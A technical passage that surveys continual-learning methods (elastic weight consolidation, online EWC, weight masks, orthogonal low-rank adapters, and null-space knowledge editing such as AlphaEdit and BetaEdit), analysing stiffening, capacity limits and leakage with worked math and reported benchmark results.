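The Bayesian argument above covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed using a separate penalty for each earlier task to keep the weights close to both solutions. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts the first task twice. The network learned task B while a penalty held its weights near the solution for task A, so the solution after task B already reflects both tasks.

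One weight is enough to show the effect. Let tasks A, B and C have equal curvature and prefer the values $a$, $b$ and $c$. Training on all three together would give $(a+b+c)/3$. In sequence, the weight is at $a$ after the first task and at $(a+b)/2$ after the second. Separate penalties then pull it towards both of those values while the third task pulls it towards $c$, and it settles at

$$\frac13\left(a+\frac{a+b}{2}+c\right)=\frac{a}{2}+\frac{b}{6}+\frac{c}{3}$$

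Task A now counts three times as much as task B. Huszár's alternative is a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, with importance summed over all past tasks. In this example, it pulls only towards $(a+b)/2$, with twice the strength of a single task's penalty. The weight then settles at $(a+b+c)/3$, which correctly weights the three tasks equally.

This correction doesn't prevent stiffening, because it moves the centre of the penalty but leaves the total pull on the weight the same. Huszár also noted that the bias might never appear in experiments if developers tune $\lambda$ separately for each task, because later tasks could then get larger values. The journal version of his objection, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), describes the method as "remarkably effective" despite the flaw in its derivation. The developers defended their penalty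 as "empirically valid" in *Reply to Huszár* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2018).

Later tests gave each side some support. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Progress & Compress* that a single re-centred penalty does not pull the weights back towards the values that suited the oldest tasks. When they trained a very small network on five permuted-MNIST tasks without tuning it, separate penalties preserved performance on the first task better. On a sequence of 50 handwritten alphabets, the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they retained the first alphabet. Huszár's single penalty also needs much less storage, because it keeps one set of old weights and one set of importance values however many tasks there are.

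### A ceiling on stiffness

Schwarz and colleagues added a decay factor $\gamma$ below 1 to the single penalty and called the result online elastic weight consolidation. After each task, the program updates the running total of importance as

$$F^{\text{total}}_t=\gamma F^{\text{total}}_{t-1}+F_t$$

If every task contributes the same importance $F$, the total is $F(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$, which levels off at $F/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ the limit is $10F$, so in the example with equal values the weight can always move at least 1/11 of the way. (Schwarz and colleagues' loss multiplies the total by $\gamma$ once more, which raises that minimum to 1/10.) But each task's contribution shrinks by 10% with each further update, and after 22 updates about 10% of it is left.

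| Decay factor | Ceiling on total importance | Movement at the ceiling | Updates until a task has 10% of its protection left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10$F$ | 1/11 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20$F$ | 1/21 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100$F$ | 1/101 | 229 |
| 1 (no decay) | None | Falls towards zero | Never |

So the decay that caps the penalty also causes forgetting. For a task to keep a tenth of its protection after 1,000 further updates, $\gamma$ has to be about 0.9977, and the weight eventually moves only 0.23% of the way to each new optimum. Protection also decays at the same rate for a minor early task as for one that should last for the life of the model, unless someone keeps renewing it for the latter.

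Schwarz and colleagues thought a network of fixed size needed controlled forgetting. They trained one network on the 50 alphabets and then tested it on all of them. After one pass, average accuracy was 70.0% with online elastic weight consolidation, 67.3% with separate penalties and 26.2% with no protection, compared with 88.3% for a separate network per alphabet. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation between task orders. The gap was somewhat larger after five passes, at 79.2% against 76.0%, but revisiting old alphabets lets a network relearn those it has forgotten.

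The full method, progress and compress, uses two networks. The first learns each new task without any penalty, and the second, protected network then learns to reproduce the first one's answers. The first network stays plastic, but the second must still learn every task under an accumulating penalty. After one pass over the alphabets, the method averaged 70.3% accuracy, practically the same as online elastic weight consolidation alone.

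### Do penalties slow learning in practice?

On Atari, Schwarz and colleagues measured the final score on a new game after training on one to five others, as a percentage of what a network reaches when trained on that game alone. With separate penalties, the new game reached 55% after one earlier game and 54% after five. The online version went from 53% to 57%. Unprotected networks started at 117% and ended at 98%. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that accumulated importance over-constrains the network. The penalties clearly hurt learning, but nearly all of the damage was there after the first game, and four more games added nothing to it. That looks more like a penalty that was too strong from the start than like gradual accumulation. (On eight similar mazes, the online version learned the last maze better for having seen the others, though not as well as an unprotected network.)

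Peire and colleagues tracked accumulation more directly. They trained a small network on EEG recordings from one person after another, about 18 people in one data set and 12 in another. They tested online elastic weight consolidation with a decay factor of 0.9 and two other importance penalties without decay. Importance generally grew linearly, though less evenly for the method with decay, and the weights changed much less for later people than for earlier ones. The link between higher importance and smaller changes was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of method and data set, all except elastic weight consolidation on the second data set.

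This fits the one-weight calculation, but a correlation can't establish the cause. A network that has already learned what people's recordings have in common may need smaller changes for each new person even without a penalty. The penalties reduced forgetting on both data sets, but when tested on people the network had never seen, none of them did significantly better than unprotected training. Peire and colleagues add that some of the reduction in forgetting is artificial, because a network that learns less about each person has less to forget.

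### Masks that freeze weights outright

Masks replace the penalties with a yes-or-no decision for each weight or unit. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) trains a network on a task, sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the available weights to zero, and retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the surviving weights permanently. The next task can use the frozen weights but trains only the ones set to zero. At test time, the program must be given the task so that it can switch off all weights added later. Old tasks then give exactly the same answers as before.

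If each task reserves half of the free weights, 50% of all weights are still free after one task, 25% after two and 3% after five. If each task reserves only a quarter, 24% are free after five tasks and 3% after twelve. Mallya and Lazebnik reserved half for the first task and a quarter of the remaining free weights for each later one. Their image network had about 134 million weights in its shared layers, of which 67 million were free after the first task, 50 million after the second and 37 million after the third.

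Learning got worse well before the network ran out of free weights. The error rate on a data set of car models was 16.0% when it was the first task added to the original network, 18.3% when it was the second and 19.9% when it was the third. Across the three added data sets, moving a task from first to third place raised its error by about three percentage points on average. Heavier pruning would slow the decline and make the remaining room last much longer, but each task would lose some accuracy. Pruning 90% of a newly trained task's weights left it with only 5% of the network, and its error on the car models was 17.8%, compared with 15.8% without pruning.

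*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018) describes HAT, which learns a mask over the network's units for each task during training instead of pruning afterwards. Two settings control how stable and how compact the learned knowledge is, and developers can monitor how much of each layer is in use. *AdaHAT* (2026) found that HAT ran out of capacity early in a sequence of 50 permuted-MNIST tasks. Its own method lets later tasks change the protected weights by small amounts, which shrink as capacity runs short. Over the 50 tasks, its free capacity approached zero but never reached it. The method showed no advantage over HAT before about the eighth task, while HAT still had room. It avoids running out of capacity completely, but the network becomes harder to change, and the old tasks are no longer guaranteed to be preserved.

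### Importance penalties on low-rank adapters

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, applied elastic weight consolidation to large pretrained models with low-rank adapters. For each task, their method trains a new pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$, adds the product $AB$ to the model's weights, and discards the pair. A single running total of importance covers all past tasks, and the penalty is

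$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F^{\text{total}}_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2$$

The penalty applies to the product of $A$ and $B$ because the effect of changing $A$ depends on $B$. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, estimating importance separately for each matrix lowered both learning and retention scores.

Zheng and colleagues tested a vision transformer on four image data sets, with sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks. To score new learning, they divided the accuracy on each task just after training by the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone. To score retention, they measured how much of its best accuracy each task still had at the end. Each cell below gives retention first and new learning second, in percent:

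| Data set | Tasks | Plain adapter | InfLoRA | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 87.6 / 98.9 | 94.8 / 95.8 | 94.5 / 98.0 |
| DomainNet | 5 | 81.3 / 97.9 | 83.8 / 97.3 | 91.5 / 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 10 | 78.6 / 99.6 | 92.7 / 97.3 | 95.6 / 93.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 85.6 / 97.6 | 88.6 / 72.7 | 89.5 / 92.8 |

Compared with a plain adapter, the penalty improved retention by 4 to 17 points and reduced new learning by 1 to 6 points. InfLoRA, which confines adapters to an approximate null space, differed most strikingly from the penalty on ImageNet-A, where it learned new tasks badly. This agrees with Saliencro and colleagues' findings on the same data. On DomainNet and ImageNet-R, InfLoRA learned new tasks better than the penalty did, so soft protection isn't always more plastic. Zheng and colleagues used the same penalty strength throughout, and a lower one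 would have favoured new learning.

With the penalty, accuracy declined on longer task sequences but didn't collapse. Final accuracy over all CIFAR-100 classes was 90.0% with the data split into 5 tasks, 87.9% with 10 and 85.5% with 20. The plain adapter fell from 87.2% to 74.8% over the same range. On ImageNet-R with 20 tasks, accuracy was 70.2% with the penalty, 56.2% with the plain adapter and 72.3% with SD-LoRA, which keeps separate adapters for each task. The language tests, on T5-large and a Llama model with about a billion weights, used only five text-classification data sets.

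These are good results for 20 updates, but they are little evidence of what happens over hundreds. The score for new learning is an average over the sequence, so it would hide a decline from the first task to the last. Splitting one data set into more tasks also makes each task smaller, and a small task may require the weights to move less than a full-sized update would. Zheng and colleagues warn that the importance estimates become less accurate as the sequence grows, because the old ones are based on weights that the model no longer has.

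### Stiffening compared with a full subspace

If a developer updates a model 100 times on nearly identical data, an importance penalty without decay adds the same values each time, so the penalty for changing the shared weights becomes 100 times as strong as after one update. Gradient projection memory stores the relevant directions once and hardly grows afterwards. Updates that have nothing in common fill the protected subspace fastest, but their importance penalties fall on different weights and don't add up.

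Developers can also override a penalty. After 99 past tasks, giving the new data 99 times as much weight in the loss lets the one weight once again move halfway, though this worsens performance on the old tasks. The same change has no effect when the protected subspace is full, so projection protects old behaviour more firmly. A strong enough signal in new data can overcome any finite penalty, including one that protects something important.

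Stiffness is also harder to notice. A program can count a layer's free dimensions before the next update arrives, but how far a stiff weight will move depends on the curvature of the next task, which is not yet known. The decline is also steepest at the start. In the example with equal values, the weight loses half of its movement to the first past task and 90% to the first nine, while the next 90 tasks remove only nine more percentage points. Between the fortieth and forty-first updates, its movement falls from 1/40 to 1/41 of the full distance, a difference too small to show up in ordinary test scores. Comparing the model with its previous version would therefore not reveal the problem. Developers need to train a much earlier copy on the same new data and compare the model with that.

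## Orthogonal adapters in large language models

Gradient projection memory stores a set of directions for every layer and projects the gradient at every training step, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a model with billions of weights. Most continual-learning methods for language models therefore freeze the original weights and train low-rank adapters. An adapter of rank $r$ can change a layer along only $r$ directions, so the obvious way to protect old tasks is to give each new adapter directions that the earlier ones don't use. A wide layer has room for hundreds of such adapters, but accuracy drops long before that many have been added.

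### O-LoRA

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, O-LoRA (orthogonal low-rank adaptation). For each task $t$, the program adds a new pair of small matrices to every layer it adapts. $B_t$ turns the layer's input into $r$ numbers, and $A_t$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. The layer's response becomes

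$$Wx+A_1B_1x+\dots+A_tB_tx$$

The original weights and all earlier pairs stay frozen. The program trains only the newest pair, and minimizes

$$L_t+\lambda\sum_{i<t}\|A_i^{\top}A_t\|^2$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the new task and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of $A_i^{\top}A_t$ compares one column of an old adapter with one column of the new adapter, and it is zero when the two are at right angles. After training, the program can add $A_tB_t$ to the model's weights, although it must keep $A_t$ to calculate later penalties. Wang and colleagues phrased every task as an instruction, so the model doesn't need to know at test time which task it is facing.

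The method stores no old data and no old gradients. Wang and colleagues assume instead that the old adapters already contain the directions of the old gradients. Suppose this is true, so that the old gradient has the form $A_iC$ for some matrix $C$. By the first-order approximation from the first section, which holds for small changes, the old loss then changes by

$$\langle A_iC,\,A_tB_t\rangle=\mathrm{tr}(C^{\top}A_i^{\top}A_tB_t)$$

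This is zero when $A_i^{\top}A_t=0$.

### Input directions and output directions

Gradient projection memory offers a stronger guarantee because it leaves the layer's response to protected inputs unchanged. The penalty above can't guarantee this because it applies to the adapters' output directions. In the toy layer from the first section, the old input (1, 1, 0) produced the response (1, 1). Suppose the old adapter changes only the first output and the new adapter changes only the second, so their output directions are at right angles. If the new adapter adds the dot product of the input and (1, 0, 1) to the second output, the response to the old input becomes (1, 2).

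Later papers disagree about whether O-LoRA's constraint applies to the input or output side. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) places it on the output side, as Wang and colleagues do, while *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) places it on the input side. The input version is closer to gradient projection memory but still protects much less. A new adapter has no effect on an old input only if that input lies entirely within the old adapters' input directions. A rank-8 adapter has eight input directions, while the old task's inputs may vary along hundreds. O-LoRA fills a layer slowly partly because it protects so few of the layer's directions.

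### InfLoRA and Continuous Subspace Optimization

*InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) chooses the adapter's input directions before training. The program runs the new task's data through the model, records the inputs to each layer, and subtracts the part that lies in the protected subspace. It then takes the $r$ strongest directions of the remainder as the rows of $B_t$, freezes them, and trains only $A_t$. Every row of $A_tB_t$ is a combination of the rows of $B_t$, whatever values $A_t$ takes, so even an optimizer such as Adam can't push the update into the protected subspace. After each task, the program adds the task's main input directions to the protected subspace, using an energy threshold as gradient projection memory does.

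Liang and Li acknowledge that this leaves less room for each new task. They start with a threshold of 95% or 98% and raise it steadily until it reaches 100% at the last task, so the developer has to know the number of tasks in advance. In their experiments, the number of free dimensions stayed well above zero in every layer.

Fixed input directions may leave out something the new task needs. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lets the directions change during training. At each step, the method removes the part of the gradient that lies in the historical subspace, which covers all earlier tasks. It finds the strongest directions of the remainder (15 to 70, depending on the data set), takes an Adam step within them, and converts the result back into a change to the full weight matrix. It recomputes these directions at every step or every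 20 steps, so the total change over a task can have a much higher rank than any single step. It also keeps a compressed summary of the task's gradients. When the task ends, it adds the directions that hold about 98% of the summary's energy to the historical subspace.

Cheng and colleagues state that this leaves the layer's responses to old inputs unchanged, but their printed equations don't support the claim. They remove the historical part of the gradient as $MM^{\top}G$, which multiplies $G$ from the left and so removes output directions. Preserving the responses to old inputs requires removing $GMM^{\top}$ instead, as gradient projection memory does. The experimental results don't depend on this guarantee.

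### How many adapters fit

If each adapter uses $r$ directions in a layer of width $d$, and all of them must be at right angles, the layer has room for at most

$$N=\left\lfloor\frac{d}{r}\right\rfloor$$

adapters. With a width of 4,096, that is 512 adapters of rank 8, 256 of rank 16 or 64 of rank 64. A developer can stretch the budget by giving easy tasks smaller adapters, and *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Orthogonal-Subspace Adapter Tuning in LLMs Continual Learning* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the size for each task.

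This count applies to O-LoRA, where an adapter's rank is also the number of directions it reserves. InfLoRA protects the inputs of each task, which usually takes many more directions than the adapter uses. If each task needs 200 directions and none overlap, the earlier limit of 20 tasks therefore still applies to InfLoRA, even with adapters of rank 8.

Continuous Subspace Optimization can also store more directions per task than it uses at any one step. On ImageNet-R, its summary could hold up to 120 directions per task. Six tasks using the full 120 would take up 720 of the 768 dimensions in a vision transformer layer. Cheng and colleagues trained on up to 20 tasks, so in the longest runs the average task can have added at most 38 directions.

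### Results from four to 24 updates

Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-large, a language model with about 770 million weights, using sequences of four and 15 text-classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, in percent:

| Training method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation on the whole model | 50.3 | 45.1 |
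| A new adapter per task, without the overlap penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| A separate model per task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| All tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

O-LoRA did better than separate models by 5.8 points with four tasks but worse by 8.5 points with 15, where its accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 72.3% depending on the order of the tasks. A lack of dimensions can't explain the shortfall, because even at rank 16, the highest Wang and colleagues tried, 15 adapters would take up only 240 of the 1,024 dimensions in a T5-large layer.

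The longer sequence also contains different tasks, with only 1,000 training examples each, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The penalty helped about as much on the longer sequence (8.4 points) as on the shorter one (9.4 points). Wang and colleagues write that sequences of hundreds of tasks need further study.

O-LoRA also preserved general knowledge better than two alternatives, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. A version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions scored 37.5% before training on the classification tasks. Afterward, it scored 33.6% with O-LoRA, 28.6% with new adapters but no penalty, and 23.3% with a single adapter.

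*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) followed a model through 24 monthly updates of factual knowledge and found no benefit from O-LoRA. O-LoRA's average retention was 0.644, slightly below the 0.657 of an ordinary adapter trained on each month in turn.

Tests on images are more encouraging. Liang and Li divided the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and InfLoRA's final accuracy was 77.5%, 75.7% and 71.0%. Its lead over a plain adapter grew from 6.6 points with 5 tasks to 14.0 with 20. Continuous Subspace Optimization reached 82.1%, 81.1% and 78.2% on similar splits. When Cheng and colleagues removed its projection, accuracy fell by 3.0 points with 5 tasks, 4.8 with 10 and 8.5 with 20. Over this range, protection helps more as the sequence gets longer, because an unprotected model forgets more. Neither method was tested on language models in these experiments.

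### Why accuracy can fall while the layer still has room

Useful directions may be much scarcer than a layer's width suggests. A layer of width 4,096 has room for 2,048 adapters of rank 2. On the four-task benchmark, a smaller T5 model averaged 73.0% with adapters of rank 2 and 74.2% with adapters of rank 16. Wang and colleagues took this small difference as a sign that the model's gradients occupy few dimensions. If all tasks draw on the same 400 useful directions, 50 adapters of rank 8 use them up, however wide the layer is.

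The penalty's success also suggests that training pulls the adapters of different tasks towards the same directions. In a layer of width 1,024, a random direction has on average only 2.3% of its squared length in the span of three earlier adapters of rank 8. If adapters spread out at random, the penalty would have very little overlap to remove, yet it raised accuracy by 9.4 points on four tasks.

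Liang and Li tested the value of free directions more directly. They replaced InfLoRA's input directions with random ones from the same free subspace, chosen without regard to the new task. This version learned the newest task worst of the four they compared, so a free direction can still be of little use to a new task.

Strict separation also forces related tasks to use different directions. The 15-task benchmark contains four data sets of reviews labelled by sentiment: Yelp, Amazon, IMDB and SST-2. At rank 8, O-LoRA reserves 32 directions for these, though one shared adapter might need only eight. The model can still use what it learned from the first set of reviews, because the old adapters remain active, but it can't refine that knowledge along the same directions. *ChainLoRA* (2026) argues more generally that separating tasks too strongly reduces the capacity left for later ones. None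 of these experiments measured how much of O-LoRA's shortfall on 15 tasks came from separating related tasks.

The overlap penalty is a soft constraint, so training can still produce overlap if that lowers the new task's loss enough. The right strength for the penalty also seems to vary. In one of the 15-task orders, Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for the first 11 tasks and 5 for the last four, and in another they lowered it to 0.02 for a single task. A developer who is updating a live model can't rerun the whole sequence to find such values. The penalty also depends on the scale of $A_t$. Dividing $A_t$ by 10 and multiplying $B_t$ by 10 leaves the adapter's effect unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times smaller, so the penalty can be small even when the directions aren't at right angles.

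*Beyond Endpoint Scores* tracked the overlap between the newest adapter and the earlier ones. The overlap rose almost linearly from 0.0020 at the second update to 0.0476 at the twenty-third, then jumped to 0.2017 in the last month, which had about a quarter less training data. The paper says the rise is consistent with growing pressure on the subspace but doesn't establish a general mechanism.

The measure's notation suggests that it adds up the overlap with every earlier adapter. If so, the observed value has a simpler explanation, because a constant overlap of 0.002 with each of 22 earlier adapters would give a total of 0.044, which is close to it. If the layer were getting crowded, the overlap per adapter should rise, but it hardly did. These figures therefore look more like leakage, the accumulation of small violations of orthogonality, than a shortage of free dimensions.

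### A solvable model with two tasks

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) analyses adapters in a network simple enough to describe with exact equations. Two fixed "teacher" networks, each with five hidden units, generate the correct answers for two tasks. A "student" network with ten hidden units learns the first task by ordinary training. Its weights are then frozen, and it learns the second task through an adapter and a new output layer.

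As the number of inputs grows towards infinity, the random fluctuations of training average out. Marchetta and colleagues derived a closed set of differential equations, exact in this limit, for the overlaps between student, adapter and teachers. The equations give the error on both tasks throughout training, and the results below come from solving them for particular settings.

The solutions show that low rank alone doesn't prevent forgetting. If training on the first task stops before the student's units have specialized in individual teacher units, an adapter forgets less than full fine-tuning, though it learns the second task more slowly at first. Once the units have specialized, the adapter forgets as much as full fine-tuning does. Forgetting also depends on which units the adapter changes. Freezing the five units most important to the first task greatly reduced forgetting, while freezing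 the five least important made it worse than freezing none.

The model also contains a small, exact case of capacity exhaustion. Let $K$ be the number of student units, $\kappa$ the number frozen, $L$ the adapter's rank and $M$ the number of teacher units. For a student that has specialized, the second task is learnable only if

$$\min(L,\,K-\kappa)\ge M$$

With ten student units and five teacher units, freezing five of the student's units leaves just enough room for an adapter of rank 5. If eight are frozen, the student never properly learns the second task, whatever the adapter's rank. Heavy freezing does little harm in a student that hasn't specialized, because a few units are enough to reach the modest accuracy it achieves in training. A shortage of room may therefore show only when a task requires high accuracy.

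The theory covers a single switch between two tasks, so it can't describe how protection builds up over many updates. Marchetta and colleagues also warn against applying its numbers directly to large, deep networks.

### Accuracy on the newest task

An average over all tasks can't distinguish a model that forgets old tasks from one that learns new tasks badly. Wang and colleagues report only averages for O-LoRA, so their results leave open how much of the gap on 15 tasks was due to lost plasticity. Marchetta and colleagues give the two separately for a sequence of six image tasks. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on five further tasks of ten classes each. The mask in the table freezes the channels (the network's equivalent of hidden units) that matter most to earlier tasks:

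| Training on later tasks | Accuracy on each new task just after learning it | Final average over all tasks | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional weights | 89.1% | 74.5% | −15.9 points |
| All convolutional weights, with mask | 84.9% | 78.3% | −7.2 points |
| Adapter | 85.9% | 75.2% | −11.9 points |
| Adapter, with mask | 84.3% | 78.7% | −6.1 points |

The masked adapter had the best final average and the worst accuracy on new tasks. Most of that loss came from using an adapter at all, and the mask added only 1.6 points. But the mask covers half the channels after the first task and another 5% after each later one, so a twelfth task would have no free channels. The figures for new tasks are also averages over five tasks, so a decline towards the end would not show.

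*Beyond Retention* (Meng, 2026) reports language models' accuracy on the newest task when trained with a method called Orthogonal Subspace Wake-up. Before each new task, the method briefly trains a temporary copy of the model on a few stored examples from old tasks and records the gradients. It then projects the new task's gradients away from the main directions of those gradients. Meng calls the result "structural safety", which refers to keeping structured skills such as coding, not to refusing harmful requests.

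Meng trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on opinion classification, meeting summarization, Python coding and science questions. The model scored 73.0% on the science questions with the method, the same as with unprotected training, and 67.0% with replay of old examples. The evidence that the method protects old skills is weak. The coding score was 10.57%, compared with 10.50% for unprotected training and 8.37% for replay, and results on opinion classification and meeting summarization were slightly worse than with unprotected training.

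Four tasks are too few to test whether this method runs out of room to learn, and it may never do so. The program recalculates a small set of protected directions before each task instead of adding to the previous set, and the adapters have millions of trainable weights. A longer sequence of tasks would mainly show whether so few directions can still cover all the old tasks.

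## Leakage: when protection fails before the room runs out

The adapter experiments in the previous section covered at most 24 updates to a language model. Knowledge editing allows much longer sequences because each edit changes only one fact, and researchers have applied 10,000 edits to a single model. The protection of the best-known null-space editing method leaks a little with every edit, although in theory the method leaves all other recorded knowledge unchanged. On some models the damage is total within 5,000 edits, before the method runs out of directions in which the weights may move.

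### Facts as keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward module with two weight matrices. Editing methods treat the second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. Its input is a key $k$ that encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and its output is a value $v=Wk$ that encodes the answer, "Paris". To edit the fact, these methods change $W$ so that the same key produces a different value.

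*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) follows the same three steps as earlier methods. It first adds noise to the model's internal states and gradually restores them to see which layers, when restored, bring back the right answer. In Llama-3-8B, it edits layers 4 to 8. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model give the new answer, without changing any weights. Finally, it calculates the change to $W$ from a formula.

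AlphaEdit's contribution is in that last step. It represents what the model already knows by recording the keys of 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. It then finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue is the energy of the recorded keys along its direction, so a direction with an eigenvalue of zero is unused. The unused directions become the columns of a matrix $U$, and multiplying by the projector $P=UU^{\top}$ removes everything outside them. As in gradient projection memory, a projected change $\Delta P$ can't alter the response to any recorded key, because $PK_0=0$.

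Let $K_1$ contain the keys of the new facts, $V_1$ their new values and $K_p$ the keys of all earlier edits. The program minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages changes to earlier edits. If $R=V_1-WK_1$ is the required change in output, the solution is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\right)^{-1}$$

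AlphaEdit protects the original knowledge with a hard constraint and past edits with a soft one. It calculates $P$ only once, before the first edit.

The case of a single fact shows how room and stiffness enter the formula. Let $s=\|Pk\|^2$ be the squared size of the part of the key that lies in the free directions. The first edit then achieves a share $s/(1+s)$ of the required change, which is 90% if $s$ is 9 but only 20% if $s$ is 0.25. If the keys of $n$ earlier edits had the same free part, the share falls to

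$$\frac{s}{1+(n+1)s}$$

This can't exceed $1/(n+1)$, so past edits stiffen the layer much as importance penalties do.

The original tests applied edits in batches of 100. CounterFact, the main data set, consists of deliberately false facts, so the model can't have learned them already. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an earlier method that protects old knowledge with a penalty alone. Scores on six general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits. But accuracy on facts about related subjects, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The keys of those facts may not be among the 100,000 recorded ones, so the formula doesn't guarantee that they are protected.

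### An approximate null space

The guarantee has a more basic gap. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that $K_0K_0^{\top}$, the covariance of the keys, typically has full rank. When it does, at least one recorded key has a nonzero component in every direction. No eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the true null space contains only the zero vector and a strict projector would block every edit.

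AlphaEdit avoids this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.01, while *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports that the released code uses 0.02. Directions with eigenvalues below the cut-off count as free even though old keys use them slightly. When the program edits one fact, the response to an old key $k_0$ changes in proportion to the overlap between $Pk$ and $k_0$, which is now small but not zero.

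How fast the leaks add up depends on their directions. If each of 10,000 edits shifts an old response by the same small amount, the total shift is about 100 times that amount when the directions are unrelated, and 10,000 times when they are all the same.

Liu and colleagues measured leakage as the total change in the layer's responses to the recorded keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's, even though AlphaEdit uses a hard constraint and MEMIT a soft penalty. This can happen because AlphaEdit has no specific penalty for disturbing old keys along the directions it treats as free, whereas MEMIT penalizes disturbing them along every direction.

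Their method, BetaEdit, makes two changes. It puts the missing cost back by adding

$$\lambda_1\|(W+\Delta P)K_0-V_0\|^2$$

to the objective, where $V_0$ contains the original responses. It also extends the hard constraint to past edits by recalculating $P$ every 1,000 edits, using the past keys as well as the original ones.

### Ten thousand edits

Liu and colleagues tested both methods with one fact per edit, which they consider the hardest setting. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. Each cell gives the success rate on CounterFact after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits, in percent:

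| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0 | 97.3 / 0 / 0 | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 / 85.3 / 0 | 98.5 / 0 / 0 | 98.0 / 90.3 / 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 97.8 / 74.5 / 27.2 | 98.9 / 95.9 / 82.6 | 98.8 / 96.6 / 86.0 |

(MEMIT here also includes a penalty for disturbing past edits.) A zero means the whole model has broken down, not just that the latest edit failed. The broken models that Liu and colleagues tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, scored 10.0 on a measure that averages over the four answer letters. A model that always picks the same letter gets about that score. With BetaEdit, Llama-3-8B still scored 57.4 after 10,000 edits, compared with 60.1 after 300.

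BetaEdit slowed the damage without stopping it. Llama-3-8B ranked the correct answer first for 21.8% of related facts before editing and 10.2% after 10,000 edits. The success rates cover all edits made so far, so we can't tell from them whether the model was losing old edits or failing to learn new ones.

The breaking point also depends on the data. After 5,000 edits on ZsRE, a set of ordinary question-answer pairs, AlphaEdit still succeeded 84.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 89.1% on Qwen3-4B. After 10,000 edits, both success rates were zero.

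### Why more protection made the models last longer

Liu and colleagues found that models did worse when they removed BetaEdit's hard protection of past edits and kept everything else. Llama-3-8B collapsed by 5,000 edits on both data sets. Qwen3-4B collapsed by 5,000 on CounterFact and between 5,000 and 10,000 on ZsRE. GPT-J did not collapse, but its success on CounterFact fell from 86.0% to 81.4% after 10,000 edits. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the models had been running out of free dimensions, because protecting more directions would then have made them collapse sooner.

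Removing even the soft protection of past edits did more harm. All three models, including GPT-J, then broke down within 2,000 edits, whereas success was at least 95.6% with the soft protection in place. In tests on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, adding the hard protection to MEMIT and two other editing methods kept all three methods working through 10,000 edits.

A simple calculation suggests why this helps. Suppose all the keys share one direction, perhaps because every subject is a name, and each edit pushes the weights the same way along it. The program searches for each new value starting from the layer's current output, so the push doesn't shrink merely because earlier edits have already pushed. Without protection of past edits, 1,000 edits add up to 1,000 pushes. With a soft penalty for each past edit, the $t$-th push is only about $1/t$ as large, and the total is

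$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{1000}\approx7.5$$

The rest of each edit has to use directions specific to its own subject, where it disturbs less. Protecting past edits therefore also keeps the weights closer to their original values, which limits the damage to everything else.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which protecting past edits makes the total weight change smaller, assuming that edits never oppose one another. They also tried three other ways to shrink the updates: doubling the penalty for disturbing old knowledge, protecting random keys instead of the real past ones, and discarding the smallest entries of each update. These slowed weight growth somewhat but made the edits less successful. The benefit seems to depend on protecting the directions that earlier edits used.

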